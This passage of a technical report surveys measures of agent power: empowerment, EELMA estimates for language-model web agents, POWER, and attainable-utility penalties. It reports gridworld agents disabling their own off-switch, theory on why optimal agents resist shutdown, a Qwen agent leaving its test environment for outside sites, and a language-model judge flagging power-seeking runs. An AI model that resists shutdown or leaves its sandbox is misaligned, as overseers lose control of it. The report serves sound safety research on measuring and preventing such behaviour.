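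| Amplifier, offset known | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Path entropy measures the variety of outcomes, which doesn't distinguish the noise source from the steerer. When β is 0, the drain gets the maximum occupancy score because the operator is free to press any button, even though none of the buttons does anything. When β is 1, the noise source scores twice as high as the steerer.

### Several agents acting at once

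Other agents are a further source of disturbance. *Multi-Agent Empowerment* (2026) extends the linear formula to groups by treating everyone else's actions as noise. If each agent controls one number, an agent's empowerment is

½ log₂[1 + s²P / (N + Σ rₘ² Pₘ)],

where P is the power of its own pushes, s is their amplification and N is the noise in its sensor. Pₘ is the power of agent m's pushes, and rₘ is their amplification by the time they affect the first agent's outcome. With several dimensions, each agent divides its power by water-filling, but the best division depends on what the others do. The agents' divisions are therefore recalculated in turn until none of them can gain by changing its own, a situation known as a Nash equilibrium.

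Suppose a driver's pushes on a steering wheel have a power of 1 and an amplification of 10, and the sensor noise has variance 1. A driver alone has 3.33 bits of empowerment. If a second driver of equal strength also holds the wheel, each has only 0.50 bits. Raising the amplification to 1,000 would give a lone driver 9.97 bits but leave each of the two at 0.50, because it magnifies the other driver's pushes equally. The formula underestimates the empowerment of drivers who can predict each other, since each can allow for the other's pushes.

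The researchers first simulated two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent controlled the torque on its own pendulum and tried to maximize its empowerment over that pendulum's angle. When one agent was much stronger, it usually swung its pendulum to the top and held it there, while the tendon restrained the weaker agent's pendulum. When the agents were similarly strong, both could reach the top, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent did. If one agent instead maximized the other's empowerment, the other could reach the top even if its motor was too weak to get there when each agent maximized its own.

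They then simulated a flock of 125 agents that tended to turn the same way as their neighbours. Without further control, the flock soon moved in a single direction and the agents' average empowerment over their own headings fell. When each agent steered to maximize its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. In a flock of 100, the researchers made 99 agents maximize the empowerment of the remaining one. The 99 lined up, the chosen agent moved in the opposite direction, and its empowerment rose.

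## Empowerment estimated for language-model agents

The calculations for pendulums and flocks need numerical states and known equations of motion. A language-model agent, such as a chatbot that operates a web browser, has neither, because it reads text and acts by writing text. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates such an agent's empowerment from records of its behaviour. The work began at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. According to MATS's *Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, the original aim was to measure the power of agents that might come to seek power. The published paper mainly presents the measure as a way to assess an agent's abilities without designing tasks for it.

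### Why counting fails with text

In a small game, one can count how often each action in each state led to each later state, then calculate the mutual information from the frequencies. This fails with text because counting treats "the agent is at (2, 1)" and "the agent stands on square (2, 1)" as different states. If nearly every description is unique, nearly every state appears in the record with only one action, so the measured information falls towards zero however much influence the agent has.

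Capacity is even harder to calculate, because it depends on actions the agent never took, and a browser agent can type anything into any text box. Song and colleagues therefore drop the maximum from the definition and estimate "effective empowerment", the mutual information between actions and later states under the agent's actual policy. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this kind of information is only a lower bound on empowerment.

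For a state s, an action a and a later state s₊, the quantity is

effective empowerment = average of log₂ [P(s₊|s,a) / P(s₊|s)].

The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely. Suppose an agent clicks two links on a page equally often, and the first always leads to a form while the second never does. The probability of reaching the form is 0.5 overall and 1 after the first link, so clicking the first link scores log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit.

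### How the estimator works

Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, estimates this logarithm without first estimating the two probabilities:

1. Run the agent many times. From each run, take a state, the action that followed and a later state.
2. Convert each text into a list of numbers with an existing language model that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A small trainable network then compresses each list to 32 numbers.
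3. Train one network to encode the present and another to encode the later state, so that multiplying their outputs gives a high score when the two belong together. The training contrasts the real later state with later states from other runs.
4. Do this both with the present state alone and with the present state plus the action.
5. Subtract the first score from the second, and average over the record.

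The difference between the scores with and without the action indicates how much the action helps to pick out the real future from the false ones. With ideal training, the score with the action approaches log P(s₊|s,a) − log P(s₊), and the score without it approaches log P(s₊|s) − log P(s₊), each up to a constant. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels log P(s₊) but may not fully cancel the constants. The leftover constants, together with limited data, can make an estimate negative, even though true mutual information is never negative.

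### Accuracy in two games

Song and colleagues checked EELMA in two text games where outcomes can be counted, and its estimates were sensible in both. In Gridworld, GPT-4o-mini moved around a 5×5 grid with boxes. The estimates were very low when fixed boxes confined the agent to two squares, higher when it had a way out, and higher still when it could move the boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved four disks between three rods, under the rule that a larger disk can't go on a smaller one. Legal moves scored well above illegal ones, which changed nothing.

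They then used a small language model to reword every description. The table gives the average estimates in bits.

| Method | Gridworld | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, fixed wording | 0.134 | 0.295 |
| EELMA, fixed wording | 0.149 | 0.223 |
| Counting, varied wording | 0.011 | 0.082 |
| EELMA, varied wording | 0.155 | 0.025 |

Varied wording badly distorted the counts in both Gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi. It hardly affected EELMA's estimates in Gridworld but badly distorted them in the Tower of Hanoi, where they were 0.27 bits too low on average. Song and colleagues report a root-mean-square error of only 0.127 bits for the same case. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because the root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the error in the average if both cover the same states with the same weights. In an appendix, Song and colleagues acknowledge that EELMA performs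 less well in the Tower of Hanoi and suggest that the rewording may have lost information about the disks.

They also asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge empowerment directly, and found its answers 10 to 25 times too high. But their prompt asked for a score from 0 to 10, and they treated those scores as bits, so the comparison is not a fair test.

### Reasoning, memory and model size

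In both games, Song and colleagues found that the estimates rose and fell with each agent's discounted reward, which is higher when the agent reaches its goal in fewer steps. Removing the instruction to reason before acting lowered the estimate from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent see its previous three responses raised the Tower of Hanoi estimate from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference for Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2.

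One experiment also calculated the capacity, using the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. As the researchers made the games harder by adding boxes or disks, the agent's effective empowerment fell further below the capacity, meaning that it used less of the control still available to it. Its reward also fell.

### Websites and customer service

The more realistic tests used WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. Song and colleagues report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between empowerment and discounted reward on three of the four sites, and no clear relationship on the shopping site. On the copy of the discussion site Reddit, three of the models scored as follows:

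| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 |

The model that completed the most tasks has the lowest empowerment estimate of the three. It took more steps than GPT-4o, which reduced its discounted reward, but that reward was still higher than GPT-4o-mini's. With only four models, a rank correlation can be at most 0.8 after one such reversal. The reported figures are therefore probably ordinary linear correlations, and GPT-4o's high scores would contribute a great deal to them.

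Across all sixteen combinations of model and site, the rank correlation was 0.39. Chance alone would produce a correlation that far from zero about one time in seven. The observed correlation was still higher than those for simpler measures, such as 0.09 for the entropy of the agent's actions.

Song and colleagues also tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. On airline tasks, the empowerment estimates rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, as did the rewards. On retail tasks, where the models completed only 3% to 7%, smaller models had higher estimates. They made up many different invalid commands and received many different error messages. Since each message depended on the command, the mutual information was high.

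An inspector could avoid this by leaving error messages out of the description of the outcome. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, similarly limited what counted as an outcome when they trained agents to maximize empowerment in a survival game. They counted only changes to an agent's inventory, so that the agent couldn't score by controlling its hunger or injuring itself. The agents learned to gather resources, make tools and build shelters at night.

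### Finding the password

The experiment closest to the original concern about power used a shop's administration site. Song and colleagues switched off automatic login, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. It never logged in without the memory, and GPT-4o-mini never logged in at all.

The estimate rose sharply when the agent typed a correct username or password. After averaging within each run, the mean estimate was 0.268 bits for correct entries and −0.094 for incorrect ones. For passwords alone, the figures were 0.154 and −0.112. For usernames, the difference was not statistically significant, partly because the agent typed only 22 wrong ones. EELMA was given no information about which actions were important, so it could help an inspector find them in a long record.

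However, the average over individual actions was higher for correct usernames (0.448 bits) than for correct passwords (0.210 bits), even though a username alone is not enough to log in. One possible reason is that an agent that types the right username has probably already seen the password. Typing the username would then predict a successful login without causing it. If the description of the state omits what the agent remembers, EELMA's estimate for typing the username includes an effect that comes from the agent's memory. Making the agent type the username when it had not seen the password would separate the effect of typing from the effect of memory.

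The experiment doesn't show that EELMA detects power-seeking, because the agent needed to log in to do its assigned work. The prompt that Song and colleagues publish for their web tests gives the address of the password page. They acknowledge that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent seeks power. A better test would offer the agent access that its task didn't require.

In 43 of 106 runs on the Reddit tasks, Qwen left the test environment for outside addresses, most often the real Reddit. Its reward was low, but its estimated empowerment was about as high as that of o3 and GPT-4o-mini. Song and colleagues consider this score inflated because the agent was doing nothing useful. A safety inspector might find the high score useful, but could not tell from it whether the agent was escaping or lost. About a fifth of the outside visits were to blank pages, which suggests that it was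 often lost.

*SysAdmin* (2026) approaches power-seeking more directly, by asking a language model to judge whether agents tried to gain power. The judge flagged 1.82% of tasks. It flagged all forty runs in which the instructions told the agent to acquire privileges and resist shutdown. Human reviewers rejected 11 of the 51 positive verdicts they checked. A judge can consider whether an action exceeded the agent's instructions, which mutual information does not measure.

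### Would a random agent score well?

Song and colleagues didn't test a random agent, or the same model with more randomness in its choices. This omission matters because EELMA estimates realized information, which random actions can maximize.

Over several steps, a random agent may lose this advantage. On a website where it can always go back, its later clicks soon erase the effect of the first one, whereas an agent with a purpose keeps moving in the same direction. EELMA measures effects several steps ahead, so it should give aimless wandering a lower score where actions are easy to undo, but a random agent could still score very well where actions have lasting effects.

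The correlation between estimated empowerment and reward also depends partly on the variety of goals that Song and colleagues assigned. They gave the agents in the games randomly chosen goals, so a good player would move left on some runs and right on others from the same position. If every run had the same goal, a perfect player might always take the same action in a given position, and its estimated empowerment would be zero.

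Their theoretical argument shows that effective empowerment sets a minimum for average reward, but only over very long horizons. It also assumes that goals are spread evenly over all states, that every state stays reachable, and that the agent favours actions that serve its current goal. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, prove a similar guarantee for capacity when the number of states is finite and no kind of goal is favoured. They also show that this guarantee can fail without those conditions. With continuous states, for example, an agent can have unlimited empowerment but almost no ability to adapt to a new goal.

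The closest experimental evidence is mixed. The retail tasks show that erratic behaviour can raise the estimate. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026), making choices more random increased the entropy of language agents' actions without making those actions depend more on the agents' reasons or memories. That experiment did not measure effects on the environment, so we don't know how the added randomness would have affected EELMA's estimate. A simple check would be to run one model on the same tasks at several levels of randomness.

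### What an agent could do, and what it thinks it could do

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, separate several quantities that researchers call empowerment. Objective empowerment uses the real probabilities that link actions to observations, so it measures the control the situation allows in principle. Subjective empowerment uses the agent's beliefs about those probabilities. For example, a driver who doesn't know the brakes have failed has more subjective than objective empowerment.

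Wilson and colleagues also distinguish potential empowerment, which allows any choice of actions, from actual empowerment, which allows only actions consistent with the agent's preferences. A footballer with the ball in front of an open goal could kick it anywhere but will certainly shoot, so the player's actual empowerment is low. Ideally, one would measure "true empowerment", or what the agent can do given its mistakes and preferences, but Wilson and colleagues have no working definition of it.

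A simulated T-shaped maze illustrates the distinctions. Cheese is at the end of one arm and an electric shock at the end of the other, with the sides chosen at random. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it cannot leave and keeps getting whatever it found there. The simulation gives the agent correct beliefs about these rules, so its subjective and objective empowerment are equal.

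| Position | Distinguishable actions | Potential empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 |
| In either arm | 1 | 0 |
| At the cue | 3 | 1.585 |

At the start, going left and going right each give an even chance of cheese or shock, so they count as one action. They become different actions once the agent has seen the cue, much as reading the offset gives the amplifier's operator control. An agent that likes cheese always visits the cue and then takes the cheese, so its actual empowerment is zero throughout, even at the cue, where it has the most control.

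The result depends on what the observations in the maze include. In a standard software version, they include the agent's position, so every action leads to a distinct observation and empowerment is already at its maximum at the start. Wilson and colleagues removed the position, and suggest counting only observations that the agent cares about. They also propose that people should govern highly empowered agents by shaping their preferences instead of imposing external constraints, but a result from a maze with three actions is very little evidence for that.

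In these terms, EELMA measures actual empowerment in the real environment. Its estimate would be zero for the cheese-loving agent, and for any AI system that reliably follows one routine, however much access it has. What the agent can really do lies between the information in its behaviour and the capacity of its situation. Song and colleagues calculated both quantities only in the games.

### Capacity from old records, and influence over other agents

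In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the upper end from existing records. Their method learns fifty policies from recordings of simulated robots, then adjusts them to make their futures as easy to tell apart as possible. The estimate was high when a four-legged robot stood beside a ball and dropped when the robot kicked the ball away. It also fell sharply at the entrance to a teleporter with a random exit. A version of EELMA adapted to the same recordings found only the broad pattern.

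Garg and colleagues could not calculate the true values, so they judged the results by whether they looked reasonable. Their method also keeps the learned policies close to the recorded actions, so it will probably miss abilities that the recordings don't show. They did not test a language model, but the approach suits a company that has large logs of its agents' work and can't safely let the agents experiment. Logs of people's actions might similarly be used to monitor how much power users keep as they hand work to AI systems.

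Song and colleagues also note that EELMA doesn't capture an agent's indirect influence on what other agents believe and do. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) measures this influence against a default, much as Dahl did with the president and the Senate. One AI agent tries to persuade, deceive or coerce another, and the researchers compare the results with those from runs in which nobody told the first agent to exert influence. The outcomes include whether the second agent approves a request, how a negotiation ends and how far a research project drifts from its original direction.

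The first agent doesn't always follow the instruction, so the effect of giving the instruction differs from the effect of an attempt. Suppose the instruction raises the share of runs with an attempt from zero to 50%, and raises approvals by 10 percentage points. If it works only through those attempts, each attempt raises the chance of approval by 20 points on average. Unlike a score in bits, this figure concerns an outcome the researchers chose in advance, so it can't reveal influence over anything they didn't think to record.

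## POWER and attainable utility: how well an agent could do across many goals

Empowerment ignores how much outcomes matter, so twenty light switches score far above one button that launches a missile. An alternative is to average how well an agent could do at each of many possible goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, call this average POWER. They wanted to know whether agents with very different goals would all tend to keep their options open and resist shutdown, so they needed a definition of power that wasn't tied to one goal. They started from a view common in philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. On this view, money adds to an agent's power because it helps with most goals, and physical restraint reduces it because it hinders most of them.

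### An average with two corrections

In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a goal is a reward function R, which gives every state a number. The optimal value V*(s), or attainable utility, is the total reward that a perfect planner could expect to collect from state s onwards. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and farsighted agents have a γ close to 1. Somebody then chooses a probability distribution over reward functions, often called the prior, and

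POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)].

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and can't change the reward it gets there. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every state has a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, the optimal value is 10. Subtracting the current reward leaves 9, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 1. If γ is 0.99, the optimal value is 100, subtracting the current reward leaves 99, and multiplying by 0.01/0.99 gives 1 again. POWER is therefore a weighted average of future rewards, on the same scale as the rewards themselves.

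Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a POWER of 2/3, the average value of the larger of the two rewards. If the agent can stay in its current state but must return immediately after visiting the other, its POWER is 0.61 when γ is 0.5 and falls towards 0.58 as γ approaches 1.

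Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ and is defined even at γ = 1. In some environments, empowerment has no limit as the horizon grows, because it alternates between two values with each added step. They also prove that POWER can't exceed the average of the highest reward available in any state. An agent reaches that maximum if it can go to any state in one step and stay there.

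They show that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step, and rewards lie between b and c, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, walking through an open door changes POWER by at most 0.01. The bound does not apply if the door locks behind the agent.

POWER also measures control over a sequence of events, which empowerment can miss. Suppose a traveller chooses between two restaurants tonight and will eat at one of two others tomorrow. In one town, tonight's choice determines tomorrow's restaurant, while in another the traveller can choose separately each night. Empowerment over either night's restaurant is 1 bit in both towns. With independent uniform rewards and no discounting, the traveller can average 0.62 per night in the first town and 0.67 in the second. Turner and colleagues accept that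 measuring empowerment over whole histories could fix this problem.

### Scores for the test systems

We can apply POWER to the test systems by treating each outcome as a state that lasts forever once the command has produced it. The steerer's operator can always obtain the highest of eight rewards, which averages 8/9 if the rewards are independent and uniform. The drain gives the reward for outcome 0, and the noise source gives the average of all eight, so both score 1/2.

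The amplifier scores 8/9 if the operator can read the offset and 1/2 otherwise. The standard formalism assumes that the agent always observes the whole state, including the offset, so it gives the amplifier 8/9.

Turner and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with a lottery. Some policy picks the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that everyone who buys a ticket has the power to win. They therefore define a version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the one the agent would actually follow for each goal. In their example, an agent could end in any of five final states, but reaching two of them takes one exact action out of 10^(10^10). If rewards are independent and uniform, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random scores 1/2. It scores 3/4 once it has found the three easy states, and 5/6 if it knows about all five. This version gives the right score for the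 amplifier with a hidden offset. However, the inspector has to know what the agent would do for every goal in the distribution, which is much harder than knowing what its controls can do.

### Luck and importance

POWER can be high because the outcomes are good, even if the agent has no influence over them. Suppose almost every reward function in the distribution gives outcome 0 a high reward. In the table, that reward is 0.9, and the rewards for the other seven outcomes are independent and uniform.

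| System | POWER, all rewards uniform | POWER, outcome 0 always worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Steerer | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Drain | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Noise source | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Machine with one reliable button | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Amplifier, offset hidden | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Amplifier, offset observed | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The drain now scores almost as high as the steerer, although its operator still can't change anything. Turner and colleagues concede that if the distribution rewards only the state of being shut down, that state has the greatest possible POWER. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) rejects POWER as a measure for this reason and because it needs a distribution over rewards at all.

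Subtracting the average reward for random commands, the default that worked best for concentration, brings the drain's score back to zero. But the machine with one reliable button scores 0.31, not far below the steerer's 0.38, because its one dependable outcome happens to be valuable. With uniform rewards, the same subtraction gives the machine 0.11 and the steerer 0.39.

A reward distribution that treats all outcomes alike removes the luck. The average reward for outcome 0 then equals the average for all eight, so the drain and the noise source always score the same. But this distribution also brings back the problem of the light switches. If every arrangement of the lights gets an independent uniform reward, twenty switches have a POWER of 0.999999 and the missile button has 0.67.

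For the button to score higher than the switches, somebody has to decide that the city matters more than the lights. Suppose the city's fate accounts for 90% of the reward and the lights for 10%, with uniform rewards within each part. The person with the switches then scores 0.55, and the person with the button scores 0.65. Being able to weight outcomes by importance is the main advantage of POWER over empowerment, but the same freedom to choose the distribution can also make a drain look powerful.

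### Penalizing changes in attainable utility

Attainable utility was first used as a way to stop AI systems from causing damage. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) imagine a factory robot with a badly specified reward. Its designers can correct the reward later, but not if the robot has already broken the equipment. Broken equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers should have specified. Turner et al. therefore penalize the robot for changing how well it could pursue a set of "auxiliary" goals, a method they call attainable utility preservation (AUP).

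Let Qᵢ(s,a) be the total reward for auxiliary goal i that the agent could expect if it took action a now and then pursued goal i as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing,

penalty(s,a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|,

and the agent's reward becomes

R(s,a) − λ × penalty(s,a) / Σ Qᵢ(s,∅).

The designers choose λ, which sets how cautious the agent is. Dividing by the total attainable utility makes the penalty independent of the units of reward. The default is the null action, so doing nothing never incurs a penalty.

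The AUP penalty can be positive even when POWER stays the same, because it adds up the sizes of gains and losses across goals instead of letting them cancel. Suppose the steerer produces outcome 0 if left alone, and the operator commands outcome 5. Each outcome is final, so the agent's POWER afterwards is 1/2 in either case. But for an auxiliary goal with independent uniform rewards, the command changes the reward the agent can attain by an average of 1/3, up or down.

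Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds. In three of them, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumping into a person, or disabling its own off-switch, respectively. In the fourth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back afterwards. In the fifth, it had to leave alone a pallet that was already moving towards a person. The researchers used thirty random auxiliary goals, though five were enough.

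| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, looking one step ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, penalizing only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, default is the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, default is never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

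Both failures come from the choice of default. If the default is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop anything that is already changing, so it blocks the pallet. If the default is a world in which the agent never acted, a rescued vase counts as a departure for as long as it stays whole, so the agent collects its reward and sends the vase back to be smashed. AUP avoids both failures by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on.

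The penalty needs to cover gains as well as losses to discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that expects to be shut down can achieve more by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone doesn't apply to that gain.

The agent that looks only one step ahead fails for a different reason. If a goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Waiting one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so the penalty is only 1 point. The full method compares disabling the switch with several steps of doing nothing, after which the agent would be off and the goal would be worth nothing.

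### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. Its cells live or die according to their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earned rewards for making grey patterns or removing red cells, but nothing for leaving green patterns alone. They measured side effects by comparing the final green patterns with those that would have developed if the agent had done nothing.

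AUP used a single auxiliary goal. A neural network compressed each view of the game into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The table compares AUP with an agent trained the same way but without the penalty.

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
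| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |

A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP in two tasks, one with many green cells and one that involved removing red cells. It earned less reward in both, and usually earned nothing when new cells appeared at random. AUP was therefore the better compromise between reward and safety, but not always the safest method. With a high enough λ, the agent stopped moving.

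Turner and colleagues had not expected one random goal to be enough. They suspect that most serious disturbances reduce the attainable utility of many goals at once, so almost any goal can be used to detect them. Using four or eight auxiliary goals did not improve results further, although adding goals had helped in the gridworlds. The researchers had no firm explanation for this.

Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), recast the problem as a game in which the AI learns its real objective only after it has started acting, so it should keep doing well on every plausible objective. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces attainable utilities with arbitrary scoring functions. It also adjusts λ while the system is running, whereas AUP's designers had to find a suitable value by trial and error. This adjustment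 comes with guarantees about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes that hold for a finite amount of data.

### When two agents share a world

POWER was first defined for a single agent. A series of experiments, including Harris and simonsdsuo's *Instrumental convergence* (2022), extended it to a human and an AI that learns much faster. The simulated human first learns the best policy for each possible goal without the AI. The experimenters then hold those policies fixed while the AI learns the best response for its own goal. The human's POWER is the average value of its now outdated policies with the AI present.

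On a 3×3 grid, the human and the AI can each stand on any of nine squares, which makes 81 joint states. An agent has the most moves from the centre square. When the two agents always had identical reward functions, their POWER was equal in every state. The human had the most POWER when both agents were in the centre, because the AI's freedom of movement was useful to the human.

When the agents' reward functions were independent, the human still had more POWER in the centre, but now had the most when the AI was in a corner. The human's POWER fell as the AI's options increased. The agents' interests therefore conflicted even though their goals were unrelated.

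Some of that conflict comes from how the experimenters defined the goals. The reward functions cover joint states, so the human's random goals concern the AI's position as well as the human's own. The two would conflict less if each agent's goals concerned only its own position. The human also never adapts to the AI, which maximizes the AI's advantage.

In a larger maze, a farsighted AI could gain POWER from being able to trap the other agent in a dead end. But to trap it, the AI had to stand at the mouth of the corridor, which limited its options, so it gained more from being able to trap the other agent than from doing so.

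More power for one agent needn't mean less for another. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each of them has complete power over the pizza. Conflict arises when people want different toppings and nobody gives way.

### Which goals should count

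Turner and colleagues try to avoid relying on one distribution of rewards by considering all its permutations, which move the same rewards to different states. Suppose the futures available from state A include a relabelled copy of all those available from state B. They prove that, for any distribution, at least as many permutations give A more POWER than B as give B more POWER than A.

For example, take a distribution that always gives one outcome a reward of 1 and the others 0. There are eight ways to place that reward. The steerer scores 1 in all eight, while the drain scores 1 in one case and 0 in seven, so the steerer wins seven times and ties once. But counting wins doesn't settle every comparison, because the winner can depend on the distribution. The noise source scores 1/8 in every case and beats the drain by seven to one. If seven outcomes have a reward of 1 and one has 0, the noise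 source scores 7/8 in every case and loses to the drain by seven to one.

An optimal agent also doesn't always choose the option with more POWER. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one road leads to three possible final states and a shorter road leads to two of them. The longer road has a POWER of 3/4 and the shorter one 2/3, but the shorter road is best for two-thirds of goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting states in this way. The model normally treats shutdown as a single state with no exit, so shutdown has low POWER. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in forever but never leave. If Dreamland has a hundred states with independent uniform rewards, and the agent can stay in any of them, a farsighted agent's POWER there is about 0.99, higher than the steerer's.

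Thorstad argues that if agents really would prefer Dreamland, designers can solve the problem of resistance to shutdown by offering it. If instead a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as equivalent, he argues, we can infer little about what agents will do from the number of states. When POWER is used as a measure, the problem is coarse-graining. Merging Dreamland's states into one reduces the score to 1/2, just as a coarser sensor reduces empowerment.

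Thorstad's other main objection is that considering permuted goals reveals little about actual agents. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her doesn't hold that preference merely by chance. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes increases the number of permutations that favour crime, but doesn't make that person any more likely to commit one. Similarly, a well-trained AI might be very unlikely to have most of the goals in a symmetric distribution.

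This is a serious objection to predicting behaviour from POWER, but a weaker one to using POWER to measure capacity. A bank manager who would never steal still has the power to empty the vault. Thorstad also points out that an agent with high POWER might use it to benefit humanity, which is true of ordinary power too.

Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged that some permutations are more likely than others in practice, because designers usually try to specify good rewards, but they argued that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner later extended the theorems from optimal agents to any decision procedure that is retargetable through its parameters. Useful training methods are often retargetable, and the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. This extension addresses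 the objection that real agents are never optimal, but it doesn't show that real training is equally likely to arrive at each parameter setting, which is what Thorstad doubts.

### Comparing power without a prior

One can also compare an agent's power in different positions without assigning rewards, by comparing the sets of results it could bring about. Tarsney describes a result as a lottery, which gives a probability for each final outcome. One position gives an agent at least as much power as another if it makes available every lottery the other does, and strictly more if it also makes additional lotteries available.

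This handles the test systems well. The steerer's operator can produce any lottery over the eight outcomes by choosing commands at random with suitable probabilities. The drain always produces outcome 0, and the noise source produces all eight outcomes with equal probability. The steerer therefore ranks above both, however valuable outcome 0 is, which removes the luck problem. The machine with one reliable button ranks below the steerer but above the drain and the noise source, because its operator can choose either of their lotteries or any mixture of the two. The amplifier ranks equal to the steerer if its operator can read the offset, and equal to the noise source otherwise.

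The drain and the noise source remain unranked, because neither offers the other's lottery. Most real pairs of positions will also be unranked, because real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney therefore considers a looser ordering, in which relabelling the outcomes makes no difference. Under it, a machine that guarantees outcome 3 gives as much power as one that guarantees outcome 0. This ordering ranks more pairs, but it still doesn't rank the drain against the noise source.

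Tarsney also defines a stricter relation, in which the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others would choose the larger set, and would even accept a small risk to get it. If the larger set merely contains the smaller one, a random agent is only more likely than not to choose the larger set, because the agent may have no use for the extra lotteries.

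No ordering of this kind can rank every pair and still predict which position a random agent is more likely to choose. Tarsney's proof uses two positions, illustrated here with eight outcomes. In one, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other seven equally likely. In the other, it can raise any single outcome's probability to 30%, leaving the other seven at 10% each.

| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
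|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome worth 0, the rest worth 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, the rest worth 0 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Average agent with independent uniform utilities | 0.556 | 0.578 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from its one bad outcome, and an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of its one good outcome. Treating all outcomes alike doesn't settle which kind of agent to expect. POWER with uniform rewards ranks the two positions, but only because the uniform distribution slightly favours the second position. A different symmetric distribution could reverse the result. Tarsney briefly considers averaging the highest probability the agent could give to each set of outcomes. This needs no rewards and is close to the measures of goal attainment, but the proof applies to that ranking as well.

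The gaps matter less near the top of the ordering. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have every lottery available, so no position could rank above its own. Tarsney argues that almost complete power would be nearly as attractive to most agents, unless they already expected to do well without it or would lose a lot by seeking it. In a world of many competing agents, where none could expect to get close to complete power, the orderings would be much less useful for predicting what any of them would do.

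## Goal attainment and its mathematical link to empowerment

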